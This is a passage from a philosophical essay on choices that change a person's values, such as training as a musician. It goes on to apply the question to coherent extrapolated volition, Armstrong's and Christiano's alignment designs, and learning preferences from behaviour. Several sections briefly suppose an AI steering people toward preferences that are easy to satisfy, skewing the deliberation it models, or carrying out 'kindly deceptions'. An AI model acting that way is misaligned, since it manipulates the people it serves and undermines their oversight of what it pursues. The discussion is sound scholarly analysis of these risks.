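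Baumann concludes that a degree of satisfaction makes sense only relative to a range of options, and that Simone's two future selves would almost certainly have different ranges. Saying that one is more satisfied than the other would be like calling Jill a better athlete than Jo because Jill came second in the high jump and Jo came third in the marathon.

He thinks comparing their happiness is no easier. One of them might be capable of greater happiness than the other, so the one closer to her own maximum wouldn't necessarily be happier. They might also have different ideas of a good life. Many people would say that Ludwig Wittgenstein, who was often close to suicide, had an unhappy life, but he reportedly called it wonderful at the end.

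If Baumann is right, Simone may have no reason to choose either way. He thinks that even someone who knew everything would find no fact about which life was better for her, so his argument, unlike Paul's, doesn't depend on ignorance.

Baumann's argument applies less directly to the listener, who already prefers to stay. He says that a present preference wouldn't help Simone, because she is asking about her future good, and that the question of which person she now prefers to become is "hardly intelligible". The question seems intelligible when the listener asks it, because she likes her evenings and wonders whether to give them up for a life she doesn't yet want. If *s* counts, she has a reason to stay, whatever the units of *t*. Baumann has assumed that only her future standards matter, but whether that is true is part of what she wants to find out.

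He also accepts that some comparisons are possible. Joining the Foreign Legion would make him miserable, while civilian life would be fine. He can explain this without a common scale, since the legionnaire would dislike his life and the civilian would like his. But most people would say that someone who is delighted with her life is doing better than someone who finds hers just about acceptable, even if they have different standards. If so, there may be a common scale, but an imprecise one. Suppose that we could defend multiplying the *t* ratings by anything from 0.5 to 2. The musical life would then be worth between 4.5 and 18, so there would be no answer to whether it beats 8. If the trained listener had given it a 20, it would be worth at least 10 and would win on any defensible scale. Baumann would then be right about close cases, and the less precise the scale, the more big decisions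 would be close.

Ruth Chang proposes that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. Baumann replies that parity still wouldn't determine what Simone should do. Chang also thinks that people can create reasons by committing themselves to an option, much as Carlsmith thinks they partly create their values by choosing. Baumann doesn't deny this and claims only that Simone may have no reasons before she commits herself.

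### Judging each life by the person who lives it

Krister Bykvist accepts the comparison of 9 with 8. In *Prudence for changing selves* (2006), he holds that what it would be prudent for someone to do depends on how she feels about a life while leading it, not on how she would have felt about a life she never led. So the listener should ignore the 5 she now gives to training and the 3 her trained self would give to staying.

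Bykvist's rule helps a man who knows that he will wish he were single if he marries, and wish he were married if he doesn't. If he would dislike married life while married, but be fairly content with single life while single, then under the rule he should stay single.

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, supports this approach by showing that two attractive principles conflict. The first is that a life is good for someone just when she would favour it while leading it. The second is that one life is better for her than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led. Suppose that a woman who stays at home would rate her quiet life 0, which is neutral, and a musical life −2. If she trained as a musician, she would become fonder of everything and would rate the quiet life 8 and the musical life 6. She would prefer the quiet life either way, so by the second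 principle it is better for her. But she would favour the musical life while leading it and feel neutral about the quiet life while leading that. By the first principle, then, the musical life is good for her and the quiet life isn't, so the quiet life can't be better.

Bykvist gives up the principle about preferences, so a life can be better for someone even if she would think it worse than the other both before and after choosing it. That is odd but not absurd, since in this case she would be glad of one life and indifferent to the other.

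A more serious problem is that the rule, like Heathwood's sum, rewards people for acquiring standards that are easy to meet. Suppose the listener now rates a life spent beside a refrigerator at −20, but would rate it 10 if she took the refrigerator drug. Since 10 is more than 8, Bykvist's rule seems to recommend the drug. He assumes that the attitudes in his examples are "laundered", which includes being autonomous and authentic, so he could exclude attitudes that come from a drug. But he would then need to explain why a love of music that comes from ten years of practising scales is authentic.

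One of Bykvist's own distinctions also makes the rule less plausible for some standards than for others. A man may want to be married only on condition that he will still want it once he is married, but want to be honest in the future even if he stops caring about honesty. Bykvist uses the distinction to show why full information wouldn't always make someone's possible selves agree. But it also suggests that the man has a reason not to become a contented liar, however highly the liar would rate his own life. Bykvist could fairly answer that his rule is only about prudence, and that the man has a different kind of reason to stay honest. But then the rule doesn't settle what the man has most reason to do. The rule suits the listener much better if she values her evenings only because she enjoys them.

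### Giving each self a share

In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) described a most prudent life as one in which a person always acts to best coordinate and satisfy past, present and future desires. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) turns this kind of idea into a method by treating a person's selves at different times as a group and taking a weighted average of how much each self values an outcome.

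One of Pettigrew's examples is Aneri, who has offers to train as a police officer and to work as a conservation officer. Conservation would suit her present values, and police work would frustrate her because it leaves little room for self-direction. But if she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her very slightly better than conservation would suit her now. Bykvist's rule favours the police. On Pettigrew's approach, the answer depends on how much weight she gives to the values she would have as a police officer.

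An average gives some protection against the refrigerator drug, because it still counts the listener's present preferences. If the drugged listener would rate the quiet life at 0, taking the drug has the higher average only if her drugged self has a weight above about 0.74. But if a stronger drug made her rate the hum at 1,000, taking it would have the higher average even if her drugged self had a weight of only 0.1. Pettigrew has since used his theory to assess nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. Someone nudged into a life-changing decision may approve of it afterwards only because it changed her values.

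Pettigrew gives weight to other selves partly for moral reasons. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, he argues that people have something like a duty to their future selves, who will live with the effects of a decision, and perhaps also to past selves who made sacrifices for them. Following Derek Parfit, he also gives more weight to future selves that are more closely connected to the present one through memories, beliefs and shared values.

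Making weight depend on shared values has the awkward result that the more training changes the listener, the less her later enthusiasm counts. Suppose she would give a weight of 0.5 to a future self with her present tastes but only 0.3 to one who had come to love quartets. Since 0.3 is less than 1/3, she should stay. The trained self would lose because she had changed, so the weights would mostly protect the listener's present standards.

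Pettigrew thinks rationality places few strict limits on the weights. If the listener could reasonably choose any weight from 0.2 to 0.5, she could reasonably stay or train. That may well be true, since sensible people make such choices differently. She can then use the formula to work out what follows from favouring one self over another, but it gives her little help in deciding which to favour.

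She also has to decide which selves to include, because her trained self will never exist if she stays. Suppose she counts, for each option, only the selves who would exist if she chose it. Staying is still worth 8 and training is worth 5 + 4w, so training is better only if w is more than 3/4. If the *t* ratings are halved, training isn't better at any weight.

Yoaav Isaacs objected in 2020 that an agent should maximise expected value by her present beliefs and desires. A kind person already has some concern for what she will want later, so adding her later desires might count them twice. Isaacs's view works well for Pettigrew's example of Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. Erik would love to go now, but he presumably doesn't want to frighten an old man who would hate it. The view is harder to accept for Fernando, who can sign a binding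 agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity after he retires, although he knows that by then he would rather leave the money to his children. His present desires favour signing. If it seems high-handed of him to sign without giving his retired self any say, that is a reason to prefer some sort of average of his present and later desires.

An average still needs a common unit. Pettigrew considers several ways to find one, including the zero-one rule and methods that match a gap on one self's scale with a gap on another's. For example, the listener might assume that avoiding a day of toothache matters equally to her present and trained selves. If the gap between a day with toothache and a day without it is 1 on the *s* scale and 2 on the *t* scale, she should halve the *t* ratings, and training will then need a weight above 1/2. This seems better than the zero-one rule, because hearing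 about a job in a famous quartet wouldn't change the result. But she has to judge that toothache matters equally to both selves. A woman with a great love in her life might mind it less, and neither self's preferences show whether she does.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul thinks people facing a transformative experience should ask how much they value having new experiences and becoming new selves, instead of trying to imagine the experience and compare the two lives. The listener would set aside her forecasts of the musical life and ask whether she wants to discover what it is like. She could rationally choose to train if she is adventurous, or to stay as she is if she is contented.

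This proposal needs no common scale, because the listener can consult her current interest in discovery. But then she is choosing by her present standards, *s*. If she left out the value of discovery when she gave training a 5, and discovery is worth 4 to her, then training is worth 9 by *s* and she should do it. Someone who thought that only present standards count could agree.

Paul's proposal is more distinctive if discovery replaces the other considerations, but then it is less plausible. A shark attack or the refrigerator drug would also reveal a new kind of experience. Paul could reply that we already know enough about shark attacks to rule them out, and that discovery should decide only when we can't tell whether a new life would be good or bad. But the listener usually knows something about both lives, including that one of them involves ten years of practice. It is hard to see why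 her curiosity should outweigh what she knows, especially since she will have to go on living the life after finding out what it is like.

It is also unclear whose interest in discovery counts, since the listener may want to become someone new while her trained self wants only to go on playing. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) points out that the selves before and after a transformative choice may differ in their higher-order preferences (preferences about what to prefer). Asking what kind of person she wants to be can therefore lead to the same conflict between *s* and *t*.

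Pettigrew answers Paul's worry about ignorance differently. The listener can use evidence from other people to assign probabilities to her future ratings. If 60 per cent of people like her who train come to rate the musical life at 9, and the rest rate it at 4, its expected rating is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4, or 7. By Bykvist's rule she should then stay. *Making transformative decisions* (2024), a thesis from the University of St Andrews, objects that other people's experience can help someone recognise what is desirable but can't settle what she herself desires. That seems right about her present desires, but the evidence may still be the best she can get about what she would come to desire, provided that the other people's ratings and her own are on the same scale.

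### What people say they would consider

Paul assumes that what a new life would feel like is central to deciding whether to begin it. Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, tested this assumption with online surveys. They argue that someone can choose rationally without knowing how an experience will feel if the other considerations favour one option strongly enough. For example, suppose a woman gives 40 per cent of the weight to her partner's wishes, 35 per cent to money and 25 per cent to what having a child would feel like. Her partner wants a child, and money favours neither option. On her partner's wishes and money alone, having a child scores 0.575 (0.4 + 0.175) and not having one scores 0.175. Even if the feeling counted entirely against having a child, not having one would score only 0.425.

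The researchers asked 81 people to imagine deciding whether to become a parent, 39 to imagine deciding whether to become a vampire, and 41 to imagine choosing between living under alien rule on Earth and moving to an unknown planet. For the parenthood question, they excluded 28 people who already had children from the main analysis. The other 53 rated six considerations from 0 to 10. Talking to a partner averaged 8.66, costs 8.26, consistency with their goals 7.85, and imagining what parenthood would feel like 7.68. The differences between these four weren't statistically significant. Openness to becoming a different person averaged 6.43, and reading about the pros and cons averaged 5.45.

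Reuter and Messerli converted each person's ratings into shares of the total, and the feeling of parenthood received 17 per cent on average. They hadn't asked which option each consideration favoured, so they worked through all 32 ways the other five considerations could divide between the two options. On average, those five were enough to settle the choice in about 65 per cent of the combinations. The figure was 59 per cent for the alien question, where what the experience would feel like had the highest average rating.

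The 17 per cent is less informative than it looks, because anyone who rated all six considerations equally would have given each one sixth, or about 17 per cent. To give the feeling half the total, someone would have had to rate it as highly as the other five together, for instance by giving it a 10 and the others a 2 each. People who cared a great deal about how parenthood would feel, but also about their partners and their savings, could not have given it that much weight. The method also limits how much the unknown feeling can matter. Villiger (2023), in *Rational transformative decision-making*, notes that approaches of this kind conflict with Paul's claim that the value of the experience can always swamp everything else.

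Chituc, Paul and Crockett (2021), in *Evaluating Transformative Decisions*, suggested another explanation for the ratings. People tend to give less weight to things they find hard to evaluate, even if they care about them. Someone who knows nothing about diamonds may choose one by size alone, though he would care about clarity if he knew how to judge it. The researchers surveyed 100 childless adults aged 18 to 40 and found the same ranking of the six considerations. They then asked these people whether they would visit a possible future for 24 hours to experience being a parent, and return with vivid memories.

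Of the participants, 76 per cent said they would go, and 91 per cent of those would pay for it. The median offer was $150, but a few very large offers, of up to $10 million, raised the mean to $137,450. Among people who wanted children but weren't certain, 96 per cent would go, compared with 47 per cent of those who were certain they didn't want any. *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions* (2024) develops the same explanation in a longer article.

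These results are good evidence that many people want to know what parenthood would feel like, and that a modest rating doesn't show indifference. They are weaker evidence that people gave lower ratings because the feeling was hard to evaluate, since the study didn't test whether people would rate it more highly after learning about it. Some participants may also have wanted to travel in time. Chituc and colleagues answer that a taste for novelty wouldn't explain why uncertain people were keener to go. They also suggest asking parents considering a second child, who already know much of what the trip would teach them.

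Both surveys asked about imaginary decisions, so they show what people say they would consider, which may differ from what moves them when they choose. For a subjectivist, the answers are still relevant to people's reasons, because they are evidence of what people care about now. But neither survey asked how much weight people would give to standards they didn't yet hold. Even if most had said a weight of 0.4, the listener could still ask whether they were right.

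Reuter and Messerli asked the parents they had set aside about their past decisions and compared their answers with those of the childless participants. The only significant difference was that parents gave less importance to costs. Having children may have made them care less about money, or people who worried less about money may have been more likely to have children. Researchers could find out which by following the same people over time.

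## What this means for proposals to extrapolate human volition

The listener's choice between her present standards *s* and the acquired standards *t* mostly affects how she spends her evenings. An AI powerful enough to act on everyone's idealised preferences would make the same kind of choice for the whole world, perhaps permanently. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on such preferences. He thought that programmers who wrote their own moral principles into it might make their mistakes permanent, and that they deserved no larger say than anyone else. So the AI would first work out what humanity would want under better conditions. Humanity might turn out to want the AI to replace itself with something quite different.

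### What each clause changes

Yudkowsky defines coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as what we would wish for if a list of conditions held. Some of these conditions would only improve our beliefs or reasoning, while others would change what we care about.

"Knew more" is meant to add knowledge. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Like the man who mistook petrol for gin, he wants the same thing before and after he learns the truth. In some cases, "thought faster" also seems harmless. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, prefer a simpler method using three ropes and a teddy bear. But Yudkowsky extends this clause to cover thinking smarter, with more neurons, and enough extra neurons would turn Joe into galaxy Joe, whose ideals Joe can't understand.

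The clause "were more the people we wished we were" changes standards directly. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve out of hatred, though he tells himself that he is protecting others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition. An internalist could accept this change, because Fred loses a basic desire as a result of something he already cares about. One can still ask why his wish to be rid of hatred should overrule the hatred. Yudkowsky answers that the wish would grow stronger over the years, even after Fred gave up the island myths that now support it. That is some reason to favour the wish, though hatred can also deepen with time.

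The condition that people "had grown up farther together" could change their standards much more. The AI would simulate people influencing one another, instead of each reflecting alone, partly because social life can make people nicer. But this influence might also give them standards that nothing they now care about favours. The bigot who would refuse to spend two weeks on an island with a gay man might get the same education in the simulation as he would on the island, and the lonely student might meet her religious group there. Yudkowsky says that the AI could leave out influences that people judge not worth extrapolating, such as the most appealing trash-talk TV show, but it would then need standards for judging influences.

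The remaining clauses concern which wishes the AI should act on and how it should find them. Where the extrapolation diverges, the AI should leave options open. Where wishes conflict, strength counts as well as numbers, so a strong, settled preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60 per cent. The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" lets Fred exclude a desire from his volition, but it doesn't settle whether the present Fred or a changed Fred excludes it, which is Carlsmith's problem about choosing a procedure.

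Yudkowsky uses *distance* as a rough measure of how far an extrapolated wish has moved from what a person would now choose. At a short distance, she would readily agree with the wish if someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. A love of quartets that takes ten years of lessons is probably at a medium distance. But distance doesn't show whether a change is an improvement. The refrigerator drug would make the appeal of the hum obvious within minutes. Yudkowsky could reply that distance also depends on whether firm steps lead to the new wish, and that a drug isn't one. But the scales and exercises in music lessons aren't steps in an argument either.

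Yudkowsky wanted the AI to heed warnings from our distant selves more readily than it acts on their wishes. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop them destroying the cheesecakes they have. This is sensible when heeding the warning requires little sacrifice. But his list of practices that might horrify later generations includes sending children to school, and closing the schools because of a warning no one understands would require a large sacrifice. Later in the essay, he treats these rules about influence as optional, because they might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to correct.

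### Running a person's decisions with better beliefs

In a comment on Muehlhauser and crazy88's article, Yudkowsky explained how an AI might begin to extrapolate someone's volition. He wanted a definition that a computer could at least approximate. For example, telling a chess program to make good moves is useless, but the program can make progress if a good move is defined as one that leads to positions that pass a computable test for a win.

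The AI would observe a person and build a model that predicts her decisions. It would then separate her basic values from her beliefs, replace her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the model again. Suppose she is about to drink a glass of bleach that she takes for water. By her standards, drinking water is worth 5, drinking bleach is worth −500, and walking to the tap for a fresh glass is worth 4. She thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the glass holds bleach, so drinking from it seems to be worth 0.999 × 5 − 0.001 × 500, or about 4.5, and she reaches for it. The AI is 99 per cent sure that the glass holds bleach. Given that belief, drinking from it is worth 0.01 × 5 − 0.99 × 500, or about −495. The model now predicts that she would walk to the tap, so the AI should bring her tap water.

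This works because her beliefs change while her values stay the same. But the outgoing woman loses her taste for company when she reads in a letter that someone she loved has died. If the AI adds the news to its model of her and leaves her basic values alone, it may predict that she would still choose tonight's party. If it instead models how reading the letter would change her, it will predict that she would stay at home. She knows the same facts in both predictions, so "what she would want if she knew more" can mean two things, and the programmers have to choose between them. This ambiguity doesn't show up in the bleach case because both methods give the same answer there.

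Substituting beliefs also can't produce the trained listener's standards. At most, it shows how the untrained listener would judge an accurate forecast of the musical life. To get *t*, the AI has to change the part of the model that the substitution was supposed to leave alone.

People's values and beliefs may not be neatly separable. Yudkowsky expects an accurate model of human decisions to be very messy, and says that extracting consistent values from it would take more than adding knowledge or running the model forward in time.

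In the comments on crazy88's article, Yudkowsky also addresses acquired standards. He says that if he were addicted to heroin he would think heroin a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that later craving as a reason to give him heroin. He suggests that the AI should instead model how his *current* values judge future experiences, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he might acquire. By this rule, the AI would judge the listener's options by *s*, and *t* would matter only as far as *s* allowed. This deals with the refrigerator drug, but it is hard to combine with "grown up farther together", because people who have changed through long simulated conversations may no longer judge by anyone's current values.

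Yudkowsky's later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, drops that clause from its short definition. In the new definition, people know everything the AI knows, consider all the arguments, and have better self-knowledge and self-control. This changes their standards less than the earlier definition would, although Yudkowsky admits it is still unclear which parts of a person should control the others. He also thinks CEV is far too difficult a goal for anyone's first advanced AI.

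### Finding out what is good, or defining it

Muehlhauser and crazy88 defend CEV against the standard objections to ideal advisors by treating it as a way to find out what is good for people, not as a definition of what is good for them. CEV only has to specify, accurately enough, what sort of superintelligence an early AI should build for people to end up with what Yudkowsky calls a "Nice Place to Live". It could succeed at this even if it was sometimes wrong about how one person should spend her evenings.

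If coherent extrapolated volition is a way of finding something out, there must be something to find. A subjectivist who says that this is what people care about has to explain why someone whose standards have changed can reliably tell us what she cared about before.

Yudkowsky goes further than his defenders. In 2004 he said that he could only take the reply he would give under the improved conditions and "call it the right answer". Arbital has a full theory of this kind, on which what a person means by "right" *is* her extrapolated volition. One could combine the two views, using ideal extrapolation as the definition and the AI's attempt as an approximation, so that small errors would be tolerable. But the programmers would still need to know what they were approximating, so gaps in the definition would still matter.

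The parliament of simulated selves that Muehlhauser and crazy88 propose for finding one person's CEV avoids three of Sobel's four objections, but doesn't clearly avoid the fourth, that an informed self might think the actual person better off dead. In the comments, Yudkowsky suggests that this judgement comes from loss aversion, since people feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, and an advisor used to a magnificent life would see an ordinary one as a huge loss. Such reactions also produce circular preferences, so an AI would have to remove them anyway to get consistent advice. Removing them would correct for the contrast between the two lives, but it wouldn't help if the advisor had acquired higher standards and thought the ordinary life poor by those.

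Deciding who sits in the parliament is harder still. Mad members might get a vote, and accurate simulations might themselves be people to whom the programmers would have obligations.

Arbital describes a problem that Thomas Cederborg noticed with the bargaining. In Nick Bostrom's original proposal, members negotiate knowing that if talks fail, one of them, chosen at random, will become dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of members want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as the others' heaven is good. If talks fail, the others can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing. They would therefore hand over the entire future to avoid being tortured. The same thing could happen among one person's selves if a few of them had come to despise her. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out using a random dictator as the fallback. He adds that anyone who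 can't reliably spot such problems, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV.

To extrapolate the volition of humanity as a whole, he would include everyone now alive, but not animals or the dead. People's extrapolated wishes could still protect animals if people would come to care about them on reflection. A commenter replies that someone could equally well argue for weighting people by their present influence, or for including past or future generations.

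Yudkowsky thinks that a six-month-old's mind, extrapolated by itself, might grow into something very unlike a human adult, because the idea that infants should become adults belongs to their parents. He suspects that most people's extrapolated wishes would favour steering infants towards a human life, and most readers will probably agree. But then other people's standards guide the change, and the infant's own present standards don't authorise it.

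### Who checks the result

The programmers could look at the predicted outcome before letting the AI act, or they could appoint what Yudkowsky calls a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the outcome and answers only yes or no. Yudkowsky sees why someone might want this, but asks whether people of the past should have a veto over the future. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge with present standards might therefore reject a real improvement.

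It is risky both to check the result of an extrapolation and to leave it unchecked. On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines ancient Greeks who build a CEV machine, look at the result, and are dismayed to find no glorious deaths in battle. They may be tempted to override it. If they refuse on principle to look, an error in their program might turn the world into paperclips.

He suggests a compromise. The AI would extrapolate everyone, and the extrapolated selves of the people who contributed to the project would then approve or reject the result. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without those parts of people's extrapolated selves that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. If they rejected this too, the AI would shut down. This could protect a humane minority from a cruel majority. But the contributors' selves would have gone through the same kind of extrapolation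 as everyone else's. If some corrupting idea had taken over the others during that process, as Carlsmith fears, it might have taken over the contributors' selves as well.

### More cautious designs

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, proposes that the AI imagine much smaller changes to people. His "one-step hypothetical" estimates how a person would judge a matter if a short event, such as a friend's question or an email, brought it to mind. The AI considers many events that could happen over perhaps a week, but treats each as the first in that period, so that earlier ones don't influence the person's answer. For example, it might estimate what she would think about rights for Neanderthals if someone discovered a living tribe. She may never have considered this, but she can form a view without becoming a different person.

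This design hardly changes her standards, so nobody needs to check what they have become. But different wordings would often produce different judgements, so someone has to reconcile the answers. The listener might like the idea of learning to love quartets in reply to one email and dislike it in reply to another that mentioned 3,650 hours of practice. The method also protects bad standards along with good ones, since the bigot's first reaction to the island would be to refuse.

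Armstrong has discussed cases in which a person's standards would have changed more. Suppose a rich man says he would prioritise saving if he became poor, but he would in fact prioritise spending. Following his present view could leave him angry with his former self. Following the view he would have in poverty means relying on a preference he doesn't hold and may never hold. That preference might also depend on whether he became poor through illness, alcoholism or a bad investment. An AI that could influence which path he took could choose the preferences it would later have to satisfy, and it might choose ones that were easy to satisfy.

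Armstrong wants a method that gives acceptable results whichever set of preferences has priority, and suggests that the man might agree to freeze his preferences with some guidance from the AI. Where it is unclear whether human preferences still apply, for instance to imperfect computer copies of people, he suggests avoiding the situation. This is a reasonable precaution when a mistake could be irreversible and little is lost by waiting. For the listener, avoiding the unfamiliar life means staying at home, so the precaution favours *s*.

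*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) is cautious in another way. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's name for giving an AI a way to find its goal instead of stating the goal outright. Christiano tried to specify a goal of this kind precisely enough that pursuing it without restrictions wouldn't obviously be terrible, but he didn't think this solved the problem of controlling AI. In *Indirect decision theory*, he defines the value of a world as how good he would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection.

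This method sets no fixed limit on how far standards may move. The imagined people have to notice when their reflection is going wrong, and they can correct the method as they go. That should catch many mistakes, but not a slow drift in which each stage approves of the next. The AI might also influence the imagined deliberation so that it ends in a goal that is easy to achieve.

In a discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a commenter prefers Christiano's design to a rival because Christiano's assumes less about what morality is. The commenter also asks the rival's designer what to do about people whose social position makes them want to freeze their moral views. That question applies to Christiano's design too, because such people may stop the reflection almost at once if they run it themselves. If somebody else makes them continue, they aren't the ones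 checking how far their standards move.

### Criticisms from 2025 and 2026

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, argue in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* that much thinking about AI alignment, including CEV, assumes that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability would eventually agree. They call this assumption the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and think it is optional and doubtful, because many real disagreements survive education, information and time to think. They would have AI systems follow the norms of the communities they work in, and would use courts, negotiation and other institutions to manage conflicts between communities.

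This is partly unfair to Yudkowsky, who thought it unlikely that everyone would arrive at a single moral theory. On Arbital, he expects nearly everyone to agree about not being turned into paperclips, and wants the AI to leave people's choice of pizza toppings alone. Evidence about real disagreements suggests that CEV might cohere on much less than its supporters hope, though it doesn't show what people would think after changes as large as those he imagines.

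Leibo and colleagues also object that CEV gives an imagined state of humanity precedence over people's actual views, and treats their disagreements as errors to filter out. The objection applies even if everyone would come to share *t*, because people who now hold *s* could still ask why *t* should govern them. Following local norms avoids that question, but an AI that deferred to the norms of the bigot's town would do little to help the people he hates.

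Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, make nearly the opposite complaint. They agree that AI should follow people's aspirations instead of the preferences they reveal in practice, but object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", since whatever idealised humanity wanted would count as correct. If idealised people approved of some kindly deceptions, an AI following CEV would carry them out. Kazeev and Phan think the AI should instead aim to be competent within limits that not even extrapolated wishes can override, set by factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law.

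A floor of this kind would rule out changing people's standards by lying to them. The argument given for it is that accuracy, honesty and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goals. That supports a strong presumption against deception better than it supports an absolute ban, because a particular lie might serve everyone's goals better than honesty would. The floor also leaves most of the listener's question open, because being honest with her about both lives wouldn't settle whether the AI should encourage the lessons.

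In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues want AI to support human flourishing without assuming that flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint. They would let people and communities decide what their systems aim at. One person might choose an assistant that simply follows instructions, while another might authorise one to help her live up to her long-term goals. They contrast this consent with experts imposing goals on people.

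On this approach, the listener could ask for an assistant that reminds her to practise, and her present standards would explain why it may do so. Her consent is harder to interpret once the assistant has begun to change her. If she renews its permission every year, and each year's guidance makes her more inclined to renew it, her tenth renewal may mainly show how much the assistant has influenced her.

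## What this means for machines that learn human preferences

Before an assistant reminds the listener to practise, it has to find out what she cares about. Its only evidence is what she does, including what she clicks on, asks for and says about herself. Yudkowsky's plan for extrapolating a person's volition begins similarly, with a model that predicts her decisions. The AI then has to separate her values from her other mental habits, which it can't do from her behaviour alone.

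### Why the same behaviour fits many sets of values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function paired with a planner. The reward function gives a value to each action in each situation. The planner turns those values into choices, and it contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour.

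Suppose a neighbour offers the listener a free ticket to a string quartet every Thursday, and she always stays at home. At least four pairs fit:

| Value of home | Value of quartets | How she decides |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | She picks the better option |
| 1 | 3 | She always picks the worse option |
| 0 | 0 | She stays at home whatever she values |
| 3 | 9 | A fear of concert halls overrides her values |

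If the first pair is right, a helpful assistant will leave her alone. If the second or fourth is right, it will try to get her to the concert.

A machine can't work out what a person values just by watching her for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what she would do in every situation, and prove that every possible reward function fits that behaviour if we combine it with a suitable planner. A planner is a rule for turning values into actions, and we can always choose one that produces the behaviour, whatever the values are. Asking her doesn't solve the problem in principle either, because her answer is more behaviour, and someone who always picks the worse option might also give the wrong answer.

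Preferring the simplest explanation would not reliably rule out the silly pairs, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that some of the silliest are among the simplest. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would print the pair. Every pair has to contain enough information to generate her behaviour, and the third pair contains almost nothing else. The same is true of a pair that gives a value of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, which makes her perfectly rational. A realistic pair would also have to specify how strongly each bias affects her, so it is probably longer, though they argue for this without proving it. Reversing both the values and the planner in the realistic pair gives a pair that is about as simple but has the opposite values.

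People often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that programmers would have to supply these. The examples in Gorman and Armstrong (2022), *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, include the assumption that a red-faced person shouting insults is probably angry and not enjoying it, and the assumption that an AI should remove someone's unconscious prejudices and fears when it works out what she wants. The first is hard to dispute, but the second is a rule for idealising people. The AI can't discover from behaviour which such rule is right, so somebody has to choose one for it.

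The programmers' choice of which habits to count as mistakes matters a great deal. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends videos. Some features of the videos match viewers' preferences, and others, such as cliff-hangers, exploit their weaknesses. When the system had information about both preferences and weaknesses and was set to maximise completed videos, viewers finished about 77 per cent of them but would have been better off doing something else. When it chose the video that best fitted their preferences, they finished only about 46 per cent but were better off for watching. Gorman and Armstrong infer that it is safer to give an AI information about people's values than about their irrationalities. But they stipulated which features exploited weaknesses, and a viewer who had come to love cliff-hangers would want those counted as a preference instead.

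### From present values to later ones

If the programmers choose good assumptions and the assistant learns the listener's present standards *s* correctly, it can predict her attitude to many things she has never encountered. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that people value most things for their effects on other things they value. He calculates the value of an outcome as its value in itself plus the difference it makes to the expected value of other outcomes. If catching flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she thinks a vaccination would cut her risk from 20 to 5 per cent, then the vaccination is worth 15 to her. The same reasoning explains how we know that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom.

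This is a good method for derived preferences, but it takes basic values as given. It can't produce a love of quartets if that love would be a new basic value. The assistant might still predict, from the histories of similar people, that ten years of lessons would give the listener the standards *t*. It would then have correct models of both *s* and *t*, but more data about her would not settle which to serve. The assistant could follow any view she now has about what kind of person to become, but that would give priority to *s*.

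### Paying for information that improves a judgement

People who rate an AI's answers often know less than the AI does, so their ratings may differ from the ones they would give if better informed. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) proposes to narrow this gap by rewarding information that improves the rater's choices. In its model, the rater chooses the option with the highest expected utility given what she has heard. A piece of information is worth the utility of the option she picks after hearing it, minus the utility of the one she would have picked otherwise, minus the information's price.

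She can easily misjudge this value when she first hears the information. In one example, a forecaster gives an event a 10 per cent chance. One fact would raise her estimate to 40 per cent, and a second would lower it to 20. If a seller's reward depends on how much the forecast immediately seems to improve, the seller will reveal the first fact and withhold the second.

In the market version of the proposal, the buyer's AI agent can buy further information to decide what to buy, and it keeps all of that information for the final decision. Suppose the buyer can eat rice, raw legumes or boiled legumes, and boiled legumes are best for her. Her agent learns that rice is unhealthy, that legumes are toxic, and that boiling removes the toxins. If the agent used the fact about boiling only to decide what else to buy, and then lost it, she would eat the rice. Because the agent keeps that fact, she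 boils the legumes.

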